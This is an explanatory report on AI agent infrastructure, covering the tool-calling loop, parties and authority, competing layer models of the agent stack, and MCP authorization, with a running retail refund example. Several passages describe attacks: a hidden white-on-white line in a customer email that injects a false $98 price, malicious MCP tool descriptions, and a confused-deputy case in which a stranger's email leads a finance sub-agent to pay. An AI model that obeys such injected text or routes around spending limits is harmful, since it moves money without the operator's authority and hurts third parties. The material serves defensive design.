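# The layers of AI agent infrastructure: tools, data, orchestration and control over what agents do

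## What is an AI agent made of, and what does it mean to control one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools in a loop. On its own, a language model responds to text with more text, such as an answer to a question about a late parcel. It can work through a task with many steps if other software lets it search an order database or request a payment, and runs it again after every result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, date the first coding agents, which read files and write and run programs, to around 2023, and their widespread use to early 2025. Companies have since used agents to handle documents and customer queries as well.

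In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Chess engines and self-driving cars also run such loops, but agents built on language models can attempt a wider range of tasks. They can also work from incomplete instructions, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. This is convenient, but it means that nobody writes down the exact steps beforehand, so anyone who wants to keep an agent within bounds has to deal with its steps as the agent takes them.

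An online retailer might use an agent that reads a customer's email, looks up the order and issues refunds of up to $100 without human approval. A member of staff must approve larger refunds. This is an ordinary use of agents, and SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* gives a retailer with agents for returns and refunds as an example of the businesses that Singapore's framework affects.

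### The loop, once through

The program that runs the loop is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps apply to the refund.

The harness first assembles the context, the text the model reads when it chooses its next step. In Codex, the context consists of standing instructions, a list of tool definitions, a description of the working environment and the user's message. Each tool definition gives the tool's name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The retailer's context would contain the refund policy, the definitions of two tools (say, "find order" and "issue refund") and the customer's email about a kettle that arrived broken.

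The harness sends all this to the model, usually over a network. The model outputs either a message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. Here, it outputs a call to "find order" with the order number from the email. Nothing has happened outside the model yet, because a tool call is only text. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) treats the fact that tools are executed outside the model as central to agent architecture.

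The harness then passes the call to its endpoint, the service or system that carries it out. The order database returns a record of a $62 kettle delivered on Tuesday. The harness adds the call and the result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This time the model emits a call to "issue refund" for $62, the payment service moves the money, and the harness adds the confirmation to the context. On its third run, the model produces a reply to the customer and no tool call, so the loop ends.

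Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, because OpenAI chose to keep each request independent of the ones before it. The first lookup can therefore affect the model's second step only through the text that the harness has added, so whoever controls the harness controls the information the model receives. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent instructions across different models and harnesses, describes a similar role for the harness in the agent's actions: it registers the tools that the agent can call and dispatches the calls.

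Researchers use the word "harness" in different ways. Reid and colleagues reserve it for the software that runs the loop, and use "scaffold" for the tools, memory and services around it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness, and includes context, actions, stored state and checks in the harness. The choice matters little as long as a reader comparing two accounts notices which meaning each one uses.

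A single refund passes through more software than the loop alone suggests. The retailer's chain might look like this:

| Software | Its part in one refund | Who might run it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail or helpdesk system | Receives the email and starts the agent's task | A software supplier |
| Harness | Builds the context, calls the model, passes on tool calls | The retailer, or a platform that hosts agents |
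| Model service | Turns the context into a tool call or a reply | The model developer, or a cloud provider |
| Order tool and database | Returns the order's contents, price and delivery date | The retailer |
| Refund tool | Turns the tool call into a payment request | The retailer, or a tool supplier |
| Gateway, if there is one | A shared server through which agents' calls pass on their way out | The retailer, or a security vendor |
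| Payment service | Accepts or rejects the request and sends the money | A payment company |
| Bank systems | Credit the customer's account | The customer's bank |
| Session log | Stores the record of every event in the run | Whoever runs the harness |

### The parties

The right-hand column contains most of the parties that matter. The model developer trains the model. A platform or cloud provider runs the model, the harness or both for other companies. The operator, in this case the retailer, configures the agent and puts it to use. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) assigns to the operator the choice of models and tools, the policies, the access rights and the operational responsibility. Other companies, such as the payment company, own tools and data, and the user makes the request that starts the task. The last party is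 the third person whom the action affects, who is easy to forget because they run no software. If the retailer is a marketplace, that could be the small seller whose balance pays for the kettle.

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops models and also publishes the Codex harness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also runs the harness, the session log and the sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent runs code and edits files. A retailer that rents such a service is still the operator, even though it runs little of the agent itself.

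The authority to spend the retailer's money comes from the retailer, although the customer looks like the user because their email starts the task. Reid and colleagues use "principal" for the human or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, which in this example is the retailer. Surapani and colleagues use the word more widely, for anything whose authority a system has to keep track of, so they count agents among the principals. The wider sense is useful for designing access rules, but it does not help much to decide who answers for a mistaken refund, since, as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities.

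Users may bear some of the responsibility. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the framework for agents, holds that trustworthy deployment depends on end-users as well as developers. That applies more to the retailer's staff than to the customer, who cannot see the agent's instructions or tools.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference between them is large in agents.

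When the refund request reaches the payment company, it carries a credential, a secret such as an access token that proves the right to use a service. The token shows that the request comes from the retailer's refund tool. It also has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers, which may be little more than "refunds". Surapani and colleagues criticise common scopes for this lack of detail. A permission to send email, for instance, does not specify the recipient or the task.

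Suppose the customer's email contains a line in white type on a white background, saying that the order cost $98 and needs no lookup. If the model mistakes that line for an instruction, the email has worked as a prompt injection. The refund request that follows has a valid token and stays under $100, so it passes authentication and the payment company's scope check, even though nobody at the retailer authorized refunds based only on a customer's claim.

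Surapani and colleagues conclude that a tool call is a proposal, and that the system around the model must decide whether to authorize it. They assume that models are unreliable at making this decision, though not necessarily malicious. The retailer, for example, can write its $100 limit into the agent's instructions, which the model may or may not follow, or build it into an enforcement point, a place in the software that checks each tool call against rules and can refuse it.

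### Four powers over one refund

Control over an agent is the power to permit, observe, stop or reverse what it does. Having some of these powers without the others is more common than the word "control" suggests.

*Permitting* happens before the action. The retailer permits small refunds in advance, through its configuration, and large ones case by case, through what Reid and colleagues call approval checkpoints. In their terms, an agent with more checkpoints has less autonomy. The payment company must also permit the refund, and can reject a request that the retailer's software has approved. Permission at one point does not carry over to the next. The sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Bolin makes clear that tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which agents find and call tools and data sources, have to enforce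 their own limits.

How much a party can *observe* depends on its role. The retailer can read the session log, if it keeps one or its platform shares it. The payment company has a record of an amount, an account and a token, but not of the email that led to the payment. The model service receives the entire context each time it runs the model, so the model developer may be the best-informed outsider, although OpenAI's customers can arrange for the company not to retain their data. Reid and colleagues warn that each organisation keeps its own logs, which are not combined by default. Even a complete record helps only if someone acts on it. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight layers", which pair a monitoring system with an interface for intervening, but they concede that people may ignore the warnings if there are too many.

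*Stopping* means preventing the next step. The crudest form is a limit on the loop. Alenezi's version of the loop runs for a fixed maximum number of rounds and then hands the task over. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) explains that without an effective limit, a loop can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely. The mainstream frameworks for building agents already offer such limits. Outsiders can also stop the agent. The model developer could refuse to serve the retailer, which would halt every refund, good and bad. The payment company could cancel the token. Chan and colleagues suggest a more selective method, in which agents' traffic has a separate channel that a service could suspend during an incident without interrupting its human customers.

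*Reversing* is the weakest of the four for the retailer. It can switch off its agent in a moment, but that does not bring back the $98. Reid and colleagues say that, as a general rule, once an action has crossed an organisational boundary, the organisation that began it cannot undo it alone, and recourse runs "at human or legal speed". Banks, unlike the retailer, can void fraudulent transactions, and Chan and colleagues would like to see more such rollbacks for agents. They also note that merchants have trouble planning around sales that may be undone, and that developers and users who can count on a rollback have less reason to watch their agents, which shifts the burden of bad oversight onto whoever runs the rollback. Some actions cannot be reversed by any party in the table, such as sending one customer another customer's address.

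The retailer and the payment company both had the power to permit the mistaken $98 refund, but the retailer had to ask others for the power to reverse it. The model developer could have stopped the agent but could not have recovered the money. The customer, whose email caused the refund, could send the money back.

### Why engineers build in layers

Engineers handle this many pieces and owners in a familiar way, by dividing the system into layers. Each layer does one job and offers its neighbours a fixed interface, which is an agreed set of requests and replies. The internet is the standard example. The Internet Protocol moves small packets of data between machines but does not guarantee that they arrive. One layer up, the Transmission Control Protocol numbers the data, resends what went missing and delivers a complete stream in order. Web traffic can travel on top of that. Someone writing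 a web page does not need to know whether the packets will go by Wi-Fi or undersea cable, and a telephone company can replace copper wire with fibre without any website changing.

Anthropic's engineers first put an agent's session log, harness and sandbox into one container, a self-contained software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. They then separated the three behind fixed interfaces. The harness now calls a sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text back. If a sandbox fails, the harness receives an error message and a replacement can take over. By Anthropic's own measurements, the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%, because a session no longer has to wait for a container it may never use.

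The division also changed what an attacker could reach. In the single container, code the model wrote ran beside the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials where code in the sandbox could not reach them. Layers matter for control partly because the boundaries between them affect who can access what.

Replacing a component is rarely as simple in practice as in theory. Codex can use any model service that implements the same interface, which gives an operator some protection against being cut off by one supplier, but it ships with instructions written for particular models. A more serious problem is that an interface is hard to fix once everybody relies on it. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other what routes they offer. The protocol cannot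 verify these announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider, trying to block YouTube at home, accidentally took it down worldwide, and networks have still been slow to adopt a verifiable version. Chan and colleagues expect similar trouble with agent protocols, because a company that leaves a common protocol before the others do loses the traffic that runs over it.

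## How do the proposed models divide the agent stack into layers?

Unlike the internet, the agent stack has no agreed set of layers. An investment firm, a newsletter writer, a chip engineer and several researchers have each proposed a division into three to seven layers. They disagree largely because they designed their models for different purposes, from picking products to working out who authorized a payment.

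### Three layers of products

The simplest division, into tools, data and orchestration, comes from *The AI Agent Infrastructure Stack* (2025) by the investment firm Madrona. The firm's earlier account, *The Rise of AI Agent Infrastructure* (June 2024), sorted the parts loosely into six themes: developer tools, ready-made agents for narrow jobs, browsers for agents, memory, authentication, and a combined service for hosting and orchestration. Companies had only begun to sell these parts, and the account described developers who ran almost everything themselves, from the servers that hosted their agents to the databases that stored the agents' memory.

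The firm had settled on three layers by February 2025 and updated its account that April. The *tools* layer contains whatever lets an agent act, including browsers that software can operate, services that manage an agent's permissions and credentials, and products for finding and connecting tools, many of which use MCP. The *data* layer contains memory systems, databases, and services that turn unstructured documents into usable data. The *orchestration* layer contains frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, which developers use to make several agents work together, and "persistence engines" such as Temporal, which preserve the state of a long task. If the retailer's agent had to wait two days for a manager to approve a $140 refund, a persistence engine could save its progress.

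Madrona cites Neon, a database company, to show that agents need their own infrastructure. Neon reported that agents created databases on its service at more than four times the rate of human developers, and that one customer's coding agent created 20,000 in 36 hours. The figures suggest a new kind of demand, but they are the supplier's own count and do not include how many of the databases anyone later used.

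Madrona is open about investing in agents and their infrastructure, and has backed several companies in the area. Accordingly, it treats each layer as a market and names the companies competing in it, so a part of the stack tends to be included if a start-up can sell it. Analysts use layers in a similar way. In *The AI Stack* (2026), Futurum Group uses eight layers and looks in them for each vendor's "control point", meaning the place where customers become hard to lose, not power over an agent.

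Madrona's three layers leave out the model, the place where an agent's code runs, and governance, meaning rules on what an agent may do and records of what it did. The 2024 account named companies that host agents, such as E2B, but the three-layer account has no heading for them. It does include permissions under tools, and Madrona calls the layers "particularly defining" rather than complete. Still, a retailer that bought a good product from each layer might have nothing that checks refunds against the $100 limit or logs them.

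### Four engineering models

*The AI Agents Stack (2026 Edition)* (Perrone, 2026), which O'Reilly republished in June from Perrone's newsletter, divides the stack into six layers: models, protocols and tools, memory, frameworks, evaluation and observability, and guardrails. Guardrails filter inputs, authorize tool calls and validate results. Perrone would put authorization where the tool runs, because a filter on the agent's reply acts only after the tool has run and, for example, sent an email. Unusually, he orders the layers from most stable to least mature, so guardrails come last because the field is young, not because they depend on the evaluation tools.

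Liang (2025), in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, extends the stack down to the hardware. Liang works for the chip company MediaTek and was inspired by the OSI model, which describes computer networks in seven layers. Liang's layers, from the bottom up, are physical (chips, power and cooling), link (the networks that join the chips), neural network, context, agent, orchestrator and application. The hardware layers cover questions that hardly arise in the other models, such as whether to build faster machines or connect more of them. The agent layer alone contains stored memory, planning, tool use, code execution and access control, so anyone interested in control would have to divide it again.

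In *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, Cruz (2026) proposes adding a runtime layer between orchestration and the model. Cruz argues that orchestration frameworks set out the steps in advance and observability tools record them for later, but neither helps an agent that goes wrong partway through a task. The runtime layer has to work while the agent runs, take the history of the run into account, and be able to change what happens next. For instance, it might shorten the context or send a signal to retry, reroute, roll back or stop.

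The argument depends on a narrow view of the neighbouring layers. In a second article on the stack, about open-source tools, Perrone (2026) says LangGraph can return a failed run to an earlier step and replay it from there, which is already a kind of intervention. Cruz's two examples, both Cruz's own systems, are also weak evidence. VIGIL fails Cruz's test because it acts only after detecting a failure. Adaptive Focus Memory passes because it compresses and reweights the context during a run, which may keep an agent on task but would not stop it from issuing a refund.

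Alenezi's proposed reference architecture separates the model from a control layer, a memory layer and a tooling layer. The control layer contains the planner and the rules for retrying or halting. Access rights, audit logs, policy enforcement and tracing apply across the layers rather than forming one of their own. Alenezi drew partly on software vendors' descriptions of their own platforms, and treats these as evidence of which designs are common but not of how well they perform.

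The five models put the same functions in different places:

| Model | Identity and permissions | Memory | Code execution | Policy | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrona | Tools layer | Data layer | Not covered | Not covered, apart from permissions | Not covered |
| Perrone, six layers | No layer; guardrails check tool calls | Memory layer | Guardrails layer, as a sandbox | Guardrails layer | Evaluation and observability layer |
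| Liang | Agent layer | Context layer (the context window) and agent layer (stored memory) | Agent layer, as tool use | Agent and orchestrator layers | Orchestrator layer |
| Cruz | No layer | Runtime layer | No layer; files and operating system belong to the agent's environment | Runtime layer | Runtime layer if it can intervene; otherwise beside the stack |
| Alenezi | Across all layers | Memory layer | Tooling layer, in a sandbox | Control layer, with enforcement across all layers | Across all layers |

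Memory is the only function that all five models include. The sandbox shows how much a function's label depends on the writer's purpose. Alenezi puts it with the tools, because an agent uses it to get work done, and Perrone puts it with the guardrails, because it limits what the agent's code can access. Both are right, but a company that gave each layer to a different team could end up with two teams owning the sandbox, or none.

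The placement of the retailer's $100 limit varies even more across the models. In Perrone's, it is a guardrail. Liang's agent layer includes "credit limit control", but the orchestrator layer also enforces policy, so the limit could go in either. Cruz would enforce it in the runtime layer, and Alenezi at a gateway that every action with side effects must pass through. The choice matters because a limit inside one agent applies only to that agent, while a gateway can apply it to every agent that tries to make a payment.

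Two of the models have no identity layer, which matters once agents act for more than one person. A guardrail can check a refund against a rule about amounts, but if the rule depends on which staff member is asking, something else has to establish who that is.

### Models of function and of authority

Chan and colleagues separate the agent from the systems around it instead of dividing its internal components into layers. They define agent infrastructure as the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with, and affect, their surroundings. They exclude memory systems and cloud computing because these enable an agent's basic operation, so much of Madrona's data layer falls outside their definition. They compare agent infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which improve road safety by changing the road instead of training the driver.

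One of the three functions of this infrastructure is *attribution*, which connects actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another party. A system for identity binding, for example, would verify a person or company and link them to an agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver, and could keep the name private. An agent ID would identify one running instance of an agent, with its own history, tools and memory. Existing access tokens do some of this, but a token from one service cannot connect an agent's activity there with its activity elsewhere, or connect sub-agents with the agent that created them.

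*Interaction* covers ways of shaping how an agent deals with others. It includes the separate traffic channels and oversight layers from the refund example, protocols for messages between agents, and commitment devices such as escrow payments. *Response* deals with harm through incident reports and rollbacks.

This scheme can account for people whom the models in the table omit, such as the small marketplace seller from the refund example, who buys no part of the agent stack. With attribution, the seller could learn whose agent made the refund, and they could complain through an incident report. However, agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas an operator can benefit from oversight layers and rollbacks even if few others have them. Certification of agents, another form of attribution, could also attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite Edelman's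 2009 finding that websites with a TrustARC certificate were less trustworthy than websites without one.

Surapani and colleagues divide the stack into five levels of authority: the human user, the operator, the orchestrator, its sub-agents, and the endpoints that carry out tool calls. Authority starts with the user and should narrow on the way down, so that no level passes on more than it received. The levels do not describe where software runs or how data moves, so two endpoints at the same level may belong to different companies on different continents.

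Suppose the retailer's agent hands a photograph of the broken kettle to a sub-agent that judges the damage. The two agents are the same kind of component in a stack diagram and may run in the same framework, but the ranking places the sub-agent one level below the retailer's agent. The sub-agent should have no access to the refund tool, because it doesn't need that tool to judge the damage.

The top of the ranking fits the retailer less well. Surapani and colleagues treat the user as the source of legitimate authority, which makes sense for an employee who asks an assistant to book a flight. For a refund, the authority has to come from the operator. The review also describes a method of training models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and it allows for delegation that branches and merges. The five levels are therefore safer to read as a default order than as a fixed chain.

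### Which of these are layers?

The internet's layers have fixed interfaces and replaceable parts. A reasonable way to test whether part of an agent system belongs to a layer in the same sense is therefore to see how hard it is to replace.

Tool connections come closest. Madrona repeats Akash Bajwa's description of MCP as a potential "TCP/IP for AI agents". According to Perrone, a developer can replace one MCP server (a program that offers tools through the protocol) with another by changing a single line of configuration. Products can also build on the protocol, as web traffic builds on TCP. Composio, for instance, uses MCP to provide access to Gmail and other popular applications, so developers do not have to write a separate connection to each.

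Other parts carry over less well. Most monitoring tools export their records in a common format, OpenTelemetry, but a team that changes its evaluation framework has to rebuild its tests. Orchestration code does not carry over at all. An agent that moves from LangGraph to CrewAI needs a new codebase, according to Perrone, and most guardrails are policy code that each team writes from scratch.

It is less clear how easily models can be replaced. As the refund example showed, Codex can use any model service that implements the same interface. But Perrone warns that each closed model reasons differently, so a team that switches has to adjust its prompts, look for new kinds of failure and rerun its tests. Copper wire and fibre deliver the same bytes, whereas two models with the same customer email in their context may make different tool calls, because the interface fixes only the form of the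 reply, not the decision in it.

Perrone comes to a similar conclusion about his own diagrams, writing that the layers "don't compose". He says they connect through thin interfaces, such as a configuration file or a network call, and that a team should choose a product for each layer independently. He describes the list in his second article as the "same seven layers" as in the first, but the first had six, and the new list drops guardrails and adds browsers and coding agents. Dropping the safety layer had no effect on the rest, so the diagram is a list of product categories. Madrona's three layers are also a list, except that products within the tools layer are built on MCP.

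Among the research models, Liang presents the seven layers as a conceptual framework rather than a design to implement, although the OSI model that inspired them standardised communication between networks. Cruz comes closer to real layering, since the runtime layer must work with any model and any application without changes to either, but does not define the messages that would pass between the layers.

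Alenezi goes furthest towards turning the boundaries between layers into requirements, and argues that layers are separate in practice only when rules enforce the separation. Under these rules, the model may never call a tool directly, and every action with side effects must pass a policy gateway. Tools must have typed and versioned interfaces, so software can check whether a call has the right fields and record which version of the tool received it. Each run must leave a trace and end safely when it reaches its limits on time, money or tool calls. An auditor could check a system against rules like these, but not against a diagram alone.

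Besides the five levels of authority, Surapani and colleagues propose a stack of four layers: identity, delegation, enforcement and audit. Each layer uses what the one below produces. The record of a delegation contains a verified identity, an enforcement point evaluates the delegation, and the audit log stores the decision. A flaw in identity therefore undermines every layer above it. The parts are not yet interchangeable because there is no common vocabulary for describing the scope of a task, so one company's software cannot reliably interpret a delegation written by another's.

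### Why agents fit layering badly

Better standards could fix some of these problems, but they could not fix one that comes from how agents work, which is that text returned from the bottom of the stack can change the plan at the top. Network layers avoid this because they carry data without acting on its meaning. The Internet Protocol, for example, delivers a packet the same way whatever message it contains.

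In the loop, each tool result becomes part of the context for the next step. In Alenezi's version, the software also writes the result to memory and draws on that memory when it builds later contexts. A sentence in an order record can therefore travel from the database through the tooling layer into the context, and from there into the model's planning, even when every layer works correctly. Liang notes that a model's own output also goes back into the context and affects what the model produces next, whereas a conventional processor fetches data from memory under a program's fixed control.

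The retailer often wants tool results to change the agent's plan. If the order record contains a note that a colleague has already refunded the kettle, the agent should not refund it again. An ordinary refund program would also respond to an earlier refund, but only if a programmer had specified which field to check. The agent can act on a note that nobody anticipated, including one that a stranger planted as a prompt injection. Preventing tool results from influencing plans would remove this danger, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

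Surapani and colleagues describe the problem with two graphs. One traces authority from the user down to the endpoint, and the other traces information from documents, memory and tool results to the actions they influence. An endpoint appears in both graphs because an agent needs permission to use it and it is a source of untrusted text. In their example, an agent may be fully authorized to read an email inbox that any stranger can write to.

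For the mistaken refund, the authority graph contains a valid token and an amount under $100. The information graph records that the $98 figure came from the customer's email, not the order database. Someone who saw only the authority graph would approve the refund, and the information graph alone does not show what the agent was allowed to do. The review therefore recommends that software evaluate both graphs when the agent calls the tool.

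That would preserve a limited form of layering. Engineers could still replace a database or a sandbox behind its interface, but they could not assume that what happens in the lower layers leaves the decisions above unchanged. Someone writing a web page can make that assumption about Wi-Fi and undersea cable. The check also requires software to track where text came from after a model has summarised it or stored it in memory, which Surapani and colleagues count as an unsolved problem.

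### Choosing a model for the question

After the mistaken refund, the retailer would want to know who had authorized it. A product stack offers little help with that. The ranking of authority and a record of where the $98 came from are more useful. The marketplace seller who lost the money instead needs to find out whose agent was responsible and get the payment reversed. The infrastructure that Chan and colleagues propose is meant for such cases, though much of it does not exist yet.

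Alenezi's requirements are more useful than the accompanying diagram to a developer who is still building an agent, because the developer can test whether a tool call bypasses the gateway. Cruz's paper adds another sensible check, which is whether anything can still intervene at step 30 of a run. Liang's model suits people who plan chips and data centres, but it covers little about individual agent actions such as issuing a refund.

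Madrona's and Perrone's lists are for buyers. Both name products, and Perrone also estimates how hard each kind would be to replace. Lists like these go out of date quickly. Perrone expects the stack to "collapse", with most teams taking an increasingly ready-made version from their model provider by early 2027. He notes that providers' software kits already include memory, tool calling and basic evaluation. If he is right, the retailer will have fewer products to compare, and one company will run more of the software between the customer's email and the bank.

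## How does a tool call become an action, and where can it be refused?

A refund goes through the same steps before any money moves, whichever companies run the software between the customer's email and the bank. Suppose a customer returns a $180 coffee machine and the retailer's agent tries to refund it without the approval it needs for refunds over $100. The request passes through several pieces of software on its way to the payment company, and most of them could refuse it. They differ in how much information they have about the request and in how easily a call can bypass them.

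### From tool description to result

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises the middle of this path. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes its three components. The *host* is the application that contains the agent, the *server* is a program connected to a tool or data source, and the *client* connects the host to one server. A server can offer tools to run, resources to read and ready-made instructions called prompts.

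Before any customer writes in, the client asks the server which tools it has, and the harness adds their names and descriptions to the context. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a framework for assessing the risks of open-source MCP servers, explains that the agent chooses a tool by reading these natural-language descriptions. A bad description can therefore lead to a bad action even if the model reasons well. Surapani and colleagues warn that a malicious server can describe its tool in a way that attracts data or overrides other instructions. An honest description can also go out of date when the code behind it changes. They recommend tying a tool's approval to a particular version and description, and reviewing it when either changes.

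When the coffee machine comes back, the model outputs a call to "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. The harness passes the call to the client, which sends it to the server in a standard format for asking another program to run a named function. Without some details about the client, the request might look like this:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
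Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "4471", "amount": 180}}}
```

The lines above the gap are headers, which other software can read without opening the message below them. The protocol's latest revision, dated 28 July 2026, added the method and tool name to the headers, so gateways can now authorize calls from these alone (Model Context Protocol release post, 2026). A tool's arguments can supply further headers (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so the retailer could put the amount there too.

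The same revision removed sessions from the protocol. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of a server can answer it. This makes it easier to run many copies of a server, but a gateway can no longer use a session ID to connect a refund with earlier calls. It has to use something else, such as trace identifiers, for which the revision documents a convention.

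The server checks the access token, then uses a different credential to make its own request to the payment company. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that these relationships can cross several systems and organisations. The payment company is the endpoint, and it either sends the money or refuses. Its answer returns to the harness by the same route.

A server can also request input before it acts. It returns a result marked "input required", and the client repeats the original call with the input attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The retailer's refund server could request confirmation of the $180 refund in the same way, but the confirmation would come from the client, so the retailer would have to trust that the client had asked a person.

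### What MCP does and does not authorize

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes MCP's authorization rules optional. They apply to servers that communicate over HTTP, the web's protocol. A local server, which exchanges text directly with a host on the same machine, should instead take its credentials from its environment. If the retailer's refund tool were a local program with a payment key in its settings, MCP would add no check on who could use the key.

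For servers on the web, the rules build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving software limited access to an account. If the client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it with error code 401 and indicates where to get one. The server should also name the scope the request needs. The client then requests a token from an authorization server, which may ask a user to approve the access in a browser before issuing it.

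A client with a valid token may still lack the scope for a particular call. The server should then return a 403 code with the error "insufficient_scope" and a list of the missing scopes. The Model Context Protocol specification lets servers determine the necessary scopes from the request's arguments, so the retailer could use scopes to express its limit. A token for small refunds could cover amounts up to $100, and the server could require another scope for anything larger, in which case the $180 request would fail.

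That refusal also shows the client which scope to request. A client acting for a user should then request a broader token, and one acting on its own behalf may request one or give up. The limit therefore holds only if the authorization server requires a member of staff to approve the broader scope. If the server issues it automatically, the refusal only delays the agent briefly.

Surapani and colleagues say this procedure gives a client little access at first and more only when an operation needs it. They also note that it covers only the connection from client to server. The token does not include the identity of the person behind the task or the purpose of the refund. If the server calls the payment company or another agent, that connection needs its own rules.

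### From reading to acting

These checks matter more as agents go beyond looking things up. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 public MCP tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates and projects with no GitHub stars. Using a language model to discard entries that were not working servers or did not clearly define their tools left 19,388 servers.

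The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Tools that operate a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the increase. Payments are still a small part of the total, but the number of servers that can make them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

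The trend is probably real, though the percentages are less precise than they look. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads measure installations rather than calls, and the calculation treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a popular browser server with many separate actions weighs heavily. The early figures also rest on few downloads, with a total of about 80,000 in January 2025 compared with 14 million in February 2026. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what agents do in routine work. The data also leave out private tools and many ready-made connections in chatbots.

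Even so, the move towards browser tools makes refusal harder. A refund tool has a field for the amount, which software can compare with $100, but a browser tool may have only a screen position and an instruction to click. If the retailer limits its refund tool but also gives the agent a browser logged in to the payment company's website, the agent can still reach the same money through the browser. Stein makes a similar point about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its settings file can permit or block specific tools, but the user must review the use of potentially risky general-purpose ones, such as those that fetch data from websites.

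### The confused deputy

A customer might give the agent a stranger's order number and ask for the refund as store credit. The agent is allowed to refund any order, but the customer is entitled to refunds only on their own. If the agent complies, the customer gets the stranger's refund without breaking in or using an invalid credential. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which software with broad rights acts for someone who lacks them.

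Surapani and colleagues describe a longer case, in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user gave it permission only to read. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service makes the payment. The service can identify its caller, but it cannot trace the request back to a stranger's email.

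The confused deputy problem is older than language models, but agents make it harder to prevent because a stranger's text can affect which permissions an agent uses.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) protects against a narrower form of the problem. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to accept only tokens meant for that server and forbids it to pass a client's token to another service. A server that connects many clients to another company's service under one fixed identity must also get the user's consent for each client that registers itself automatically. Otherwise, an attacker could use the server to obtain a token the user never agreed to. These rules don't help with the stranger's order, where the correct token reaches the intended server but is used for the wrong customer.

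The retailer could have its refund server check that the signed-in customer owns the order. A more thorough solution is to give the agent no general right to refund orders. When a customer signs in, the software could instead give the agent an unforgeable reference that works only for that customer's order. Surapani and colleagues call this the object-capability approach. It prevents the confusion because the agent has no unrelated rights to misuse, but they found no agent framework that applies it from end to end. It would also be awkward for a retailer that takes requests by email, because an email address is weak evidence of who is writing.

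### Four places to refuse the $180 refund

The retailer can put its $100 limit in the model's instructions, the harness or a gateway, or ask the payment company to enforce it at the endpoint. Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for a check, including the sandbox. Moving a check away from the model and towards the endpoint makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task.

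| Place | Information available | What it can block | Calls that never reach it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | The whole context, including the customer's email | Nothing directly; they make the model less likely to request a large refund | Calls from scripts and from agents with other instructions | The retailer writes them; the model developer trains the model to follow them |
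| Harness | Tool, amount and earlier steps of the run | Any call that it would pass on | Calls from other harnesses, or from code that contacts the payment company directly | The retailer or a hosting platform |
| Gateway | Tool, amount and token, for all connected agents | Any call on its route | Calls to local tools, and direct connections to the payment company | The retailer or a security vendor |
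| Endpoint | Token, amount, account and its own payment records | Any refund request it receives | Refunds made elsewhere, such as store credit | The payment company |

The instructions are the easiest place to start. A model that follows them will send the request to a member of staff instead of calling the refund tool. It can also consider details that no rule mentions, such as a coffee machine that came back without its water tank. But if the model misreads the policy or a customer persuades it to ignore the policy, the instructions can't stop the $180 call. Surapani and colleagues accept that better training makes unauthorized requests rarer, but they treat it only as a first filter because it isn't guaranteed to work and leaves no record of a policy decision.

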